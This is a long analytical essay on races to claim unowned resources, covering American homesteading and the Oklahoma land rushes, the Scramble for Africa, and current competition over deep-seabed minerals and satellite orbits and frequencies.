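A newcomer can win most of the frontier if the incumbent commits little of its holdings to the race. Suppose a newcomer with one unit commits all of it, while an incumbent 99 times as large commits 0.5% of its holdings, or about half a unit. The newcomer supplies 67% of the effort and gets 67% of the frontier at m = 1 and 89% at m = 3. A head start under fast growth could open a similar gap.

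### Homesteads and land rushes

The settlement of the American West is the best-studied race of this kind. The Homestead Act of 1862 let the first settler to register a plot, at first up to 160 acres, get title by living on it and improving it for five years. Settlers could often buy the land for $1.25 an acre instead. According to Allen and Leonard's *Late Homesteading* (2024), the Act moved 270 million acres from public to private ownership. That makes it hard to accept Haddock's view that the American government gave away little land through first possession.

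Economists disagree about how wasteful homesteading races were. Lueck and Miceli report that Terry Anderson and Peter Hill criticised homesteading in 1990 for causing wasteful races, while Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that the waste was minimal.

The Oklahoma land rushes show racing more directly, because the government opened land there at set times. A gunshot started the first rush at noon on 22 April 1889. Apart from the "Sooners", who sneaked in beforehand, settlers could not claim land early, so they competed on speed. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) studied the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from five rushes and one lottery. They found that settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier.

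This is what Barzel's theory predicts, and it suggests that settlers' spending on speed used up some, though not necessarily all, of the land's value. Land records also suggest that far fewer people took part in the rushes than newspapers reported, which would limit the total cost.

In 1862, the United States had only a weak hold on much of the West. It was fighting the Confederacy, and foreign powers and Native tribes also had claims there. In a further reply to the critics, *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (Allen, 2019) accepts that free land and railway grants wasted at least part of the land's value, but argues that they also brought in settlers and railways that made federal ownership real, so the government could sell other land later. An earlier version of the paper, *Giving Away an Empire*, tests this argument with homestead records from Kansas, Nebraska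 and South Dakota and describes the policy as second-best. In *Why the Rush?*, Allen and Leonard (2026) argue at book length that homesteading established sovereignty without military force.

In the model, waiting until year 54 is best only if the land will still be unclaimed then. If a rival would otherwise take it in year 37, a government has to compare the cost of settling early with the loss of the land. Settling early can then be a good investment for that government. For the competitors as a group, it is still a cost of competing, because the land would have existed whoever got it.

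The policy may also have had lasting harmful effects. In *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence*, Allen and Leonard (2021) used modern satellite data to compare land homesteaded between 1862 and 1940 with land sold for cash in the same period. They found that homesteading had a negative effect on how the land is used today, and that differences in land quality, title or settlers could not explain this effect.

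Allen and Leonard counted 1,271,372 homesteads in 16 western states, and 63% of them date from after 1895, when the Confederacy was long gone and no rival was likely to take the West by force. This timing is awkward for Allen's argument. In *Late Homesteading*, the two argue that the threat had become legal. The government had taken large areas from Native tribes by doubtful means, and the tribes might win them back in court.

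To test this, they located each land grant to within a square mile and used an 1899 compilation of land cessions to separate land that tribes had given up in something like a voluntary exchange from land that the government had taken. Plots on taken land were about 42% more likely to be late homesteads. Among plots claimed after 1895, being on taken land raised the chance that a settler had homesteaded instead of buying by 8.4 percentage points, from a base of about 78%.

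Part of this pattern could arise without a government plan. A doubtful title lowers the value of land, and nobody pays $1.25 an acre for land worth less than that. Allen and Leonard include this effect in their theory, but they also have evidence of intent. In 1909, Congress allowed homesteads of 320 acres on land that officials selected. On a 1912 map of Montana, the state with the most late homesteads, 84% of the selected land was taken land.

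Once settlers had built farms on the land, a tribe that won its case could expect money but not the return of the land. Homesteading had helped the government make its seizures permanent, and the tribes suffered much of the harm.

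## The Scramble for Africa as a test case

Unlike American homesteaders, the European states in the Scramble for Africa had no government above them to decide who owned the land. They divided almost the whole continent in little more than thirty years, and no two European great powers went to war with each other in that time.

Macmillan's *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*, a textbook account, states that Europeans controlled barely 20% of Africa in 1880, mainly along the coast, and over 90% by 1914. Lenin's *Imperialism, The Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1916) starts from a lower figure, one-tenth in 1876. Such estimates depend on how much land one counts as controlled by coastal forts whose garrisons rarely left them.

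People lived in and governed the parts of Africa that Europe had not yet colonised. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) maps 46 African states that existed on the eve of colonisation, leaving out small chieftaincies and societies without a central ruler. This land was "unclaimed" only in the sense that African states could not deter European armies.

### Egypt, the Congo and the Berlin Conference

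Traders, missionaries and colonial agents on the coast had long asked their governments for money to expand inland, but until the early 1880s officials in Europe kept refusing because of the cost.

France made Tunisia a protectorate in 1881. In Egypt, the government owed large debts to European investors, and the Suez Canal was Britain's shortest sea route to India. When Egyptian army officers led a revolt against foreign control, Britain invaded in 1882 and stayed. France had shared control of Egypt's finances but took no part in the invasion, and it resented the British occupation.

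King Leopold II of Belgium acted in the Congo for himself, not for his country. From 1879 his agent, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, built stations along the river and signed treaties with local rulers. France signed a treaty with a ruler north of the river in 1880, and Portugal had an old claim to the river's mouth. Germany, which had no colonies until then, claimed four territories in Africa in 1884 and 1885.

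German chancellor Otto von Bismarck hosted fourteen states in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference*, the delegates consulted no Africans and, contrary to popular belief, did not draw specific borders. The Congo was a partial exception, because the powers recognised Leopold's claim in side agreements and sketched the outline of what became the Congo Free State, though they later revised most of those borders.

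### What "effective occupation" required

Only two articles of the Berlin Conference's General Act set rules for new claims. Article 34 required a power that took new land "on the coasts of the African continent", or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. Article 35 required the powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit.

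Articles 34 and 35 of the General Act of the Berlin Conference set a weak test for new claims. They set no deadline and no minimum garrison, and they did not cover what the powers already held. Article 34 mentions protectorates but Article 35 does not, so a government could argue that it had no duty to administer a place it merely "protected". The German Federal Foreign Office reads the articles more broadly, as requiring a power to set up structures of authority throughout a territory, so that raising a flag was not enough. But the text covers only the coasts. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that the powers later often claimed land in the interior without showing that they occupied it.

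The rules rewarded speed in two ways. A power that notified first put the burden of objecting on its rivals. Because there was no agreed test for claims to the interior, a power could also claim a coast quickly and then claim a much larger area inland, arguing that whoever held a coast had a prior right to the country behind it.

### The race for treaties

In the interior, the powers settled most claims with treaties. They had long treated African rulers as legally sovereign, so a European government needed a ruler's signature to show its rivals that it had acquired his land. Britain signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883. Paine and colleagues counted 59 a year over the next ten years.

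Under what diplomats called the principle of suzerainty, a treaty with a paramount ruler covered his whole domain, and a rival's treaty with one of his subordinates counted for little. The powers therefore sent people to find out which rulers were subject to which. Germany had agreed to a straight line as the border between German East Africa and the Congo Free State, but then learned that part of the kingdom of Rwanda lay beyond it and used this to get the border moved west to Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi river. Treaties secured less where no single ruler governed an area. British treaties kept the major Yoruba states inside Nigeria, but the Yoruba were politically divided, so France could make credible claims further west.

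The powers claimed most of Africa after the Berlin Conference. By 1887 they had claimed 56% of the land within 300 km of the coast but only 22% of the land further inland, and more than a third of that 22% was in the Congo Free State. By 1895 they had claimed 83% of the coastal land and 58% of the interior, and by 1902 they had claimed 90% of the interior. Britain reached major agreements with France, Germany and Portugal between 1889 and 1891. Much of this was "pegging out claims for the future", as the British foreign secretary Lord Rosebery put it in 1893. His government did not expect the land to be profitable yet, but assumed that someone else would take it if Britain waited. This reasoning leads to rent dissipation, although staking a claim by treaty took few resources.

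A treaty was less secure when a rival disputed it. In November 1894 the British agent Frederick Lugard reached Nikki, in the West African kingdom of Borgu, about two weeks before a French officer. Both obtained treaties. French troops later occupied the area, and when the two governments divided Borgu in 1898, Nikki went to France.

### Fashoda and the settlement of 1904

France lost the most dangerous of these races even though its expedition arrived first. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand took about two years to lead the expedition from the Atlantic coast to Fashoda, on the upper Nile. He arrived on 10 July 1898 with 132 soldiers and raised the French flag. General Herbert Kitchener had just destroyed the army of Sudan's Mahdist rulers at Omdurman when he came up the river in September with about 1,500 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops.

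Neither commander attacked. They waited for their governments, which came close to war, and in early November France ordered Marchand to leave. The next year Britain and France agreed on a border that shut France out of the Nile valley.

Marchand had carried out a fait accompli, so by Schelling's reasoning the British should have had the harder task, because they had to make him leave. But Kitchener's force outnumbered his by more than ten to one and controlled the river, and the Royal Navy could cut France off from its colonies. The British government also treated the upper Nile as part of the defence of Egypt and the route to India, which tied a remote post to holdings it would certainly fight for. France had no comparable stake, and Britain's greater force and interest outweighed Marchand's advantage of arriving first.

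In April 1904 Britain and France settled their remaining colonial disputes. France stopped obstructing the British in Egypt, and Britain accepted that France would have the leading role in Morocco, which was still an independent country.

### What happened to the people who lived there

African armies resisted the conquest in many places but seldom stopped it for long. The Zulus destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in January 1879, but a larger British army had won the war by July. At Omdurman, Kitchener's troops killed about 11,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men.

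Ethiopia kept its independence by force. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy that made his country a protectorate in the Italian version but not in the Amharic one. Menelik rejected the Italian reading, and Italy went to war. He had bought modern rifles and artillery, partly from Italy's European rivals, and on 1 March 1896 his army of perhaps 100,000 defeated about 17,000 Italian and colonial troops near Adwa, killing about 6,000. Italy's government fell, and its successor recognised Ethiopian independence that October.

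The other European powers then negotiated borders with Menelik as they did with each other. His armies conquered large areas to the south in these years, so Ethiopia joined the scramble once it could defend itself. Italy did not invade again until 1935. Adwa supports the view that the powers took African land because they could, since they stopped treating Ethiopia as open to conquest when the likely losses became too high.

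Colonization killed huge numbers of Africans. In Article 6 of the General Act, the powers promised to watch over "the preservation of the native tribes" and help suppress slavery. Leopold's agents in the Congo then forced villagers to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing people when deliveries fell short. Some estimates put the population loss from violence, hunger and disease as high as ten million, but the true number is unknown because nobody had counted the population beforehand. International protest led Belgium to take the colony from its king in 1908. In South West Africa, German forces killed perhaps 80% of the Herero and half of the Nama between 1904 and 1908. As many as 300,000 people died in German East Africa after an uprising in 1905, most of them from a famine that the army caused by destroying crops.

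The harm continued after the fighting. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018) point out in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?* that colonial governments abolished slavery but often replaced it with other forced labour, including for railways and roads.

### Did peace in Europe cause the Scramble?

Germany defeated France in 1871 and took nearly all of Alsace and part of Lorraine. No two great powers fought each other in Europe for the next 43 years, partly because of deterrence. France could not hope to retake this land alone against a larger German army, and from 1879 Bismarck built alliances that would have made an attack even more dangerous. There were still war scares in 1875 and 1887. Britain relied for its security more on its navy and the Channel than on any balance among continental armies.

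The displacement model fits France best. Bismarck encouraged the French to take Tunisia, hoping that an empire would distract them from Alsace and Lorraine and set them against Italy, which also wanted Tunisia. Italy joined his alliance in 1882, a year after France occupied Tunisia. Frankema and colleagues also count the humiliation of 1871 among what sustained a French desire for national grandeur. But many French nationalists refused to accept colonies as a substitute for the lost provinces. One of them, Paul Déroulède, is said to have complained that he had lost two sisters and the government was offering him twenty servants.

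Bismarck's own colonies are harder to explain this way. He told an explorer in 1888 that his map of Africa lay in Europe, between Russia and France. In *Germany's First Bid for Colonies* (1938), the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that Bismarck claimed African land in 1884 to pick a quarrel with Britain and so give Germany something in common with France. Hans-Ulrich Wehler later put more weight on domestic politics, where colonies could win votes and unite a divided public. If Taylor was right, European diplomacy did drive the German claims, but Bismarck made them to improve his position in Europe rather than because he could not expand there.

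The timing also counts against displacement as the main cause. The great powers kept the peace among themselves from 1815 to 1853 without dividing Africa. France's plan for the West African interior also began well before its defeat in 1871. In the 1850s Louis Faidherbe, the governor of Senegal, wanted to link the Niger to Senegal and Algeria, but the government shelved the plan in the 1860s because it was fighting in Mexico and Indochina.

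In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher attributed the Scramble to strategy and local crises. They argued that British ministers cared little for African trade but had to protect the routes to Asia. When the Egyptian revolt seemed to threaten the Suez Canal, Britain occupied Egypt and then needed to keep rivals away from the Nile. This explains Fashoda well but is less convincing for West Africa, where the French government prepared its decision to advance inland between 1876 and 1879, several years before Britain invaded Egypt. A VoxEU column by the economists who studied the West African trade describes this advance as the start of a chain reaction, in which Britain responded by securing the lower Niger.

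Other writers explained the Scramble through finance. In *Imperialism* (1902), J. A. Hobson argued that rich people in Britain saved more than they could profitably invest at home and used the state to open up new places to invest. Lenin thought that giant monopolies and banks needed exclusive control of markets and raw materials. P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins later gave the financiers and landed gentlemen around the City of London a central role. Egypt fits all of these accounts well, since European investors held its bonds, but tropical Africa does not, because British investors put far more money into the United States, Argentina and Australia than into the new African colonies.

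Trade is a better economic explanation than investment, at least for France. Hopkins had argued that falling palm-oil prices set off conflicts among African traders and rulers, which then drew Europeans in. Using data on African prices and exports from 1807 to 1939, Frankema and colleagues confirm that palm-oil prices fell, but find that prices for gum and groundnuts, the main French imports, kept rising relative to those of the goods West Africa imported until the mid-1880s. Such price gains accounted for 55% of the growth in the value of West African exports to France between 1853 and 1885, and for a third of the growth in exports to Britain. West Africa was also a significant and growing part of France's trade with its empire but a tiny part of Britain's, which may be why France moved inland first.

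Conquest was getting cheaper at the same time. Quinine protected soldiers against malaria, steamships carried them up the rivers, and machine guns let small forces defeat large ones. This made the Scramble possible but did not by itself give anyone a reason to want the land. Together with rising prices, cheaper conquest narrowed the gap between a colony's cost and its potential earnings. Frankema and colleagues do not claim this explains everything, and they admit that nobody can formally test whether France would have advanced without the price boom.

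In the model of first possession, competitors claim a resource sooner when they expect its value to grow quickly. European powers claimed most of West Africa just as the boom in its export prices was ending. Those prices then fell relative to import prices until 1939, though new railways greatly increased the quantities the colonies shipped.

On this evidence, the frontier became more attractive while deterrence in Europe stayed roughly the same. Peace in Europe probably still mattered, because governments that did not expect an attack at home could spare a few thousand soldiers for Africa, and those that feared a war with each other had good reason to settle their African disputes by treaty.

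### Who got what

Hobson estimated how much land the main colonial powers gained between 1884 and 1900. His figures cover the whole world, but most of the land was in Africa. The table lists his estimates beside each country's population at home.

| Power | Land gained, 1884–1900 (million square miles) | Share of the five powers' gains | Home population around 1900 (millions) | Share of the five home populations |
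|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.7 | 37% | 41 | 28% |
| France | 3.6 | 36% | 39 | 26% |
| Germany | 1.0 | 10% | 56 | 38% |
| Belgium (Leopold II) | 0.9 | 9% | 7 | 5% |
| Portugal | 0.8 | 8% | 5 | 3% |

Area is a crude measure, since much of the French gain was desert. Even so, the shares of land did not match the powers' strength in Europe. Germany had the strongest army on the continent and made about four times as much steel as France, yet it gained less than a third as much land.

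A head start explains part of this. Britain, France and Portugal already had trading posts on the coast, which influenced where the later colonies began. But Leopold had no foothold in Africa before 1879, so he was only about five years ahead of Germany.

The effort each country made in Africa fits the outcome better. Britain and France had the two largest navies and kept sending expeditions inland for decades. Germany took most of its African land in about a year, and Bismarck soon lost interest. In 1890 his successor gave up claims in East Africa in a deal that brought Germany Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea. Germany could have competed much harder but mostly chose not to, like an incumbent that commits only a small part of its holdings to the race.

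Leopold and Portugal did well mainly because their rivals disagreed. Leopold promised free trade to everyone and promised France the first chance to buy the Congo if he ever gave it up, so each great power found him easier to accept than another great power. But weakness helped a small claimant only while its claims did not conflict with a great power's. Portugal wanted a belt of land across Africa, joining Angola to Mozambique, and had explorers and old claims to support it. In January 1890 Britain demanded that the Portuguese withdraw from the area between the two colonies, and they did.

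### Colonial rivalry and the war of 1914

Lenin expected war once the powers ran out of unclaimed territory. While nine-tenths of Africa was still free, he wrote, they could expand by "free grabbing". Once they had taken nine-tenths of it, they could gain only by fighting over each other's shares. W. E. B. Du Bois had made a similar case in his 1915 essay *The African Roots of War*.

Morocco, one of the last places left to claim, seemed to bear this out. Britain and France had agreed on its future in 1904 without consulting Germany. In 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and declared his support for Moroccan independence, partly to test whether Britain would stand by France. Britain did, and British and French officers began to discuss how they might fight Germany together. In 1911 French troops marched to Fez, and Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir. To settle that crisis,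 Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo.

The Moroccan disputes therefore hardened the alliances in Europe. They also helped to unsettle the Balkans. France had promised Italy a free hand in Libya in return for the same in Morocco, and Italy invaded Libya in September 1911, when it saw that France was about to gain control of Morocco. Libya belonged to the Ottoman Empire, and while the Ottomans were fighting there, Serbia and its neighbours prepared to attack them. They did so in October 1912. Serbia nearly doubled its territory, which alarmed Austria-Hungary.

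Colonial rivalry helped determine which countries sided with each other in 1914, but it is a poor explanation of why the war started. The war began over Serbia, and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had a colony in Africa. Britain's worst colonial disputes had been with France and Russia, yet it fought on their side. Its relations with Germany over colonies were improving by then, and in 1913 the two had drafted an agreement on how to divide Portugal's colonies if Portugal ever gave them up.

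The signatories at Berlin tried to keep European wars from spreading to some of their African colonies. Articles 10 and 11 of the General Act allowed colonies in the Congo basin and a zone stretching east to the Indian Ocean to stay neutral if their owners went to war. German East Africa lay in that zone, but armies fought there from 1914 until 1918. When Germany lost the war in Europe, the winners divided up its African colonies.

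## The seabed and Earth orbit

States are now competing for two frontiers, the deep ocean floor and the space around the Earth. Unlike the land that European powers took in Africa, neither has inhabitants. The United States, Russia and China can each destroy the others' cities, so none of them is likely to invade another's homeland, but all three want minerals from the seabed and room for their satellites. International law forbids anyone to own either place, but governments and companies can still get exclusive rights there, often by filing first.

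### How coastal states divided the continental shelf

On 28 September 1945, President Truman claimed US jurisdiction and control over the natural resources of the country's continental shelf, the shallow submerged edge of the continent. Oil companies were learning to drill further from shore, and countries had clear rights over only a narrow coastal strip. Truman left the water above the shelf open to foreign ships.

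Other governments copied President Truman's 1945 claim to the resources of the US continental shelf, and then claimed more. In 1946 Argentina claimed the water above its shelf as well. Chile and Peru have hardly any shelf, so in 1947 they claimed everything out to 200 nautical miles (about 370 km). A government only had to publish a decree to make such a claim.

A 1958 convention gave each coastal state the seabed down to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far out as anyone could exploit it. Better equipment would therefore extend national claims, possibly to the middle of the ocean. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, warned that the most technologically advanced states would divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed making it the common heritage of mankind.

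Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, every coastal state has rights to the fish, oil and minerals within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and to the seabed beyond that where its continental shelf extends further. Under Article 77, these shelf rights do not depend on occupation or on any proclamation, whereas the colonial powers demanded "effective occupation" of each other. A state keeps its shelf even if it never drills a well, so it has no reason to drill early just to secure it.

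How much seabed each state gained depended on its geography. Landlocked states got none. The United States and France got the two largest exclusive economic zones, each covering more than 10 million square kilometres. Nearly all of France's zone lies around overseas territories it acquired as a colonial power.

Even a very weak state could win a dispute over these limits. Iceland used salami tactics, widening its fishing zone in steps from 4 nautical miles to 12 in 1958, to 50 in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. British warships escorted British trawlers into the disputed waters, where Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets and the two sides' ships rammed each other. Britain had nuclear weapons and Iceland had no navy, but Britain gave way each time because it was unwilling to go to war with an ally over cod and Iceland threatened to close an important NATO base.

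### How a company gets a site on the deep seabed

The national zones left a little over half of the ocean floor outside any state's jurisdiction. Companies most want the polymetallic nodules there, which are potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The nodules lie loose on plains four to six kilometres down. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

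A company that wants to explore there needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the Convention set up to manage these minerals. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines applications in the order they arrive and advises the 36-member Council, which decides. A contract gives the company the exclusive right to explore its site for 15 years, extendable by five years at a time, and priority over others if it later applies to mine there. A nodule site can cover up to 150,000 square kilometres, but the company must normally give back half of it within eight years.

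The Convention also makes the first comer share what it finds. An applicant must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over its data on both. The Authority chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself is meant to run. The applicant gets the other part. (For some other kinds of deposit, it can offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture instead.)

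The applicant divides the site and the Authority chooses a part, as when one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece. An applicant that made one part worth 60 and the other 40 would expect the Authority to take the 60, so it does best by making them equal. But the applicant usually understands the geology better than the Authority does. If it suspects that one part is richer than the data show, it can draw the line so that this part looks no better than the other and hope to keep it.

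The reserved-area rule should also delay claims, because each claimant has to survey twice as much seabed. If this raises the cost of a claim from 100 to 150, identical racers in the earlier example, where the asset's yield grows by 3% a year, would claim in year 37 instead of year 23. They would still compete away the whole value of their own part, but the Authority would hold the other part for someone else.

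Developing countries have not always controlled what they gained from this rule. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) signed an exploration contract in July 2011 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors NORI, whose site came from the reserved areas. NORI is now a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, as is Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which holds reserved areas under Tonga's sponsorship. The two states have an agreement with the company and may receive income, but the company runs the projects.

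The International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Authority has issued none for mining because its members have not agreed on the rules. In June 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave them two years to finish the rules, but they missed the deadline.

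### The American permit route

The United States never joined the Convention. In 1980 Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Act disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed. A licence excludes other American companies and companies from any state that has agreed to recognise it, but it does not bind anyone else.

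On 24 April 2025, *Executive Order 14285* (Trump, 2025) directed the US government to issue seabed mining licences and permits faster. The order treats seabed minerals as a matter of national security, and one of its aims is to counter China's growing influence over them. It also directs officials to report on whether an international scheme for sharing the benefits would be feasible.

Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied for a permit to mine. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply to explore and to mine at the same time. TMC USA did so the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). This area partly overlaps the sites that NORI and TOML, which belong to the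 same corporate group, hold under contracts with the Authority, so the group is claiming some of the same ground under two rival legal systems.

TMC USA had two applications pending in late November 2026:

| Application | What it would allow | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated application (replacing "Application A") | Exploration and commercial mining | NOAA found the paperwork complete; no certification yet |
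| "Application B" | Exploration only | NOAA certified it on 26 May 2026; no licence yet |

Certification means that NOAA considers the applicant eligible, but it does not permit work to start. NOAA said in a July 2026 letter, reprinted in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026), that it must complete a final environmental impact statement before it can issue a licence for Application B. Conservation groups sued over that certification on 30 September, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses NOAA of withholding documents that the public had a right to review.

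The consolidated application matters more because it covers mining. NOAA's August notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), confirms only that the application contains the required information. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* reports that the company expects a certification decision by mid-December. The company has forecast that the whole process will finish by the first quarter of 2027. At an industry conference in November, a senior NOAA official promised a first mining permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences.

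### How the Authority and China responded

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, responded within a week. Carvalho (2025), in *Statement on the US Executive Order*, argued that no state, even one outside the Convention, may mine the international seabed on its own. The United States disputes this. Carvalho also pointed out that the Convention's members must not recognise anyone's title to minerals mined outside its rules.

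The Authority has no ships to stop a mining vessel, so non-recognition is the main penalty available. It could hurt a company that needs foreign partners. TMC USA relies on equipment from Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore firm, and both Switzerland and the Netherlands belong to the Authority. Either government could pressure Allseas, much as Truman could pressure a French army that needed American supplies.

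China's foreign ministry also called the American order a violation of international law. China holds more of the Authority's exploration licences than any other country but has held off mining until the rules are ready, according to an AFP report in Space War. It therefore has a lot to gain from the Authority's system, as long as it keeps others off China's sites. If American companies began mining without penalty, China would have less reason to keep waiting.

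The Authority could have penalised The Metals Company for trying to mine under American law when the contract of its subsidiary NORI came up for renewal in July 2026. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission was already investigating NORI and TOML, another subsidiary, over the parent company's attempt. The Council nevertheless extended NORI's contract for five years on 20 July. Two days earlier, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had issued an order in a case that NORI had brought against the Authority. Nauru's government called the order a decision in NORI's favour, the Pacific news agency PINA reported. Greenpeace replied that the chamber had neither ruled on whether the Authority violated NORI's rights nor ordered the extension. The extension let The Metals Company keep NORI's contract with the Authority while applying to mine under American law.

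Members agreed unanimously at that session that only the Authority may regulate mining in the international seabed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). They also discussed asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on activities outside the Convention. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council again failed to finish the mining rules. More than 45 states now want a moratorium, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*. The American route has drawn much disapproval, but so far no company has lost a contract over it.

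### Did low value or law keep the seabed unmined?

The crew of the British research ship HMS Challenger dredged up nodules in the 1870s. A century later, several consortia tested ways of mining them, and in 1978 one lifted about 800 tonnes from the Pacific floor. Then metal prices fell, and nobody went on to mine nodules commercially.

Law was probably not the main obstacle to deep-sea mining. American companies had a law of their own from 1980, but none of the four exploration licences NOAA issued in 1984 led to a mine. Coastal states have also been free to allow deep-sea mining in their own waters without asking the Authority. Papua New Guinea granted a lease to Nautilus Minerals in 2011, but the company went bankrupt in 2019 before it had mined anything. Oil companies meanwhile drilled in ever deeper water because oil was worth the cost.

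This evidence does not rule out that the law discouraged mining. An American licence never gave title that other countries had to respect, and banks are reluctant to finance a mine whose ownership most of the world might reject. The United States also issued the licences after the metal price boom had ended, so they don't show what the consortia would have done with secure title in the 1970s.

A sale in November 2026 offers a small test with most of the legal doubts removed. The American government auctioned rights to 31.5 million acres of seabed in federal waters off American Samoa for $6 million, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. That is 19 cents an acre, compared with the $1.25 an acre that settlers could pay for farmland in the 1860s, when a dollar was worth far more. Two companies attended the auction, but only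 one bid, and it paid the minimum price, according to Van Dyke, in *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*.

The buyer will owe royalties and must still pay to find out what is there. Van Dyke says the few samples taken so far look poorer than nodules from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The auction shows that clear title alone does not make a seabed valuable, but it doesn't show what the best sites are worth.

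For those sites, law may now be the tighter limit. The Metals Company's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced when to expect NOAA's decision, so investors evidently value permission to mine. But the company has not yet shown that it can mine at a profit, and it needs investors to believe that permission is the only obstacle. Low value better explains the first few decades, but the explanation for the last few years depends on whether the company is right about its costs.

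### How governments file for orbits and frequencies

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation of outer space, including orbits. But a satellite is useless without radio frequencies, and two satellites that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the register of who may use which frequencies from which orbit. Companies must file with it through a government.

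The government first sends the ITU a description of the planned network, including its orbits and frequencies, and the ITU publishes it. The network's place in the queue depends on the date the ITU receives a complete filing. The government must then coordinate with governments that filed earlier, agreeing on technical limits so that the new network does not interfere with theirs. After that, it sends the final details to the ITU, which checks them and enters them in its Master Register. The operator has seven years from the original filing to start using the frequencies.

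Priority matters most in the geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. To secure a position there, an operator must keep a working satellite in it for 90 days. The operator does not own the position but can keep it for decades by replacing satellites as they wear out. Anyone who wants to operate nearby must avoid interfering with the satellite already there.

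Developing countries objected that the good geostationary positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. ITU conferences in 1977 and 1988 therefore reserved positions in certain frequency bands for individual countries, whether or not they were ready to use them. Like the reserved areas on the seabed, these positions prevent the first to arrive from taking everything. The ITU has no comparable plan for the low orbits where most new satellites go.

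### Paper satellites and the 2019 milestones

Filing for an orbit costs very little compared with a satellite, so some governments have filed for far more than they could launch. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, asked for 16 geostationary positions. After objections it kept six and rented positions to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in low orbits. In *One million (paper) satellites* (2023), Falle and colleagues counted filings for over a million satellites between 2017 and 2022.

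Until 2019, launching a single satellite could be enough to secure the rights for a constellation of thousands. The ITU's members then adopted deployment milestones for constellations in the main commercial frequency bands:

| Time since filing | Part of the constellation in orbit | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | At least one satellite | The filing lapses |
| 9 years | 10% | Limit of ten times the number in orbit |
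| 12 years | 50% | Limit of twice the number in orbit |
| 14 years | 100% | Limit of the number in orbit |

Suppose an operator files for 10,000 satellites but has only 300 in orbit after nine years. The ITU then cuts its entitlement to 3,000. If the operator only ever wanted 3,000, it loses nothing by overfiling. Meanwhile, every later applicant has had to plan around a network of 10,000 for nine years. The milestones stop a government from holding a large place in the queue indefinitely without launching, but they do little to discourage a serious operator from asking for too much.

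China made its largest filings in the last week of December 2025. They cover about 200,000 satellites, nearly all in two constellations of 96,714 each, called CTC-1 and CTC-2. To keep the full entitlement for these two constellations, China would need to have about 19,300 of their satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, half by the end of 2037 and all 193,428 by the end of 2039. When it filed, China had fewer than 300 satellites in orbit across its two main broadband constellations.

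With 50 satellites on each rocket, the 10% milestone would take nearly 390 launches over nine years. That pace is demanding but possible, since China launched about 90 rockets for all purposes in 2025. The next milestone would take more than 500 launches a year for three years. China may not intend to build all of these satellites, but filing gave it an early date for any it does build.

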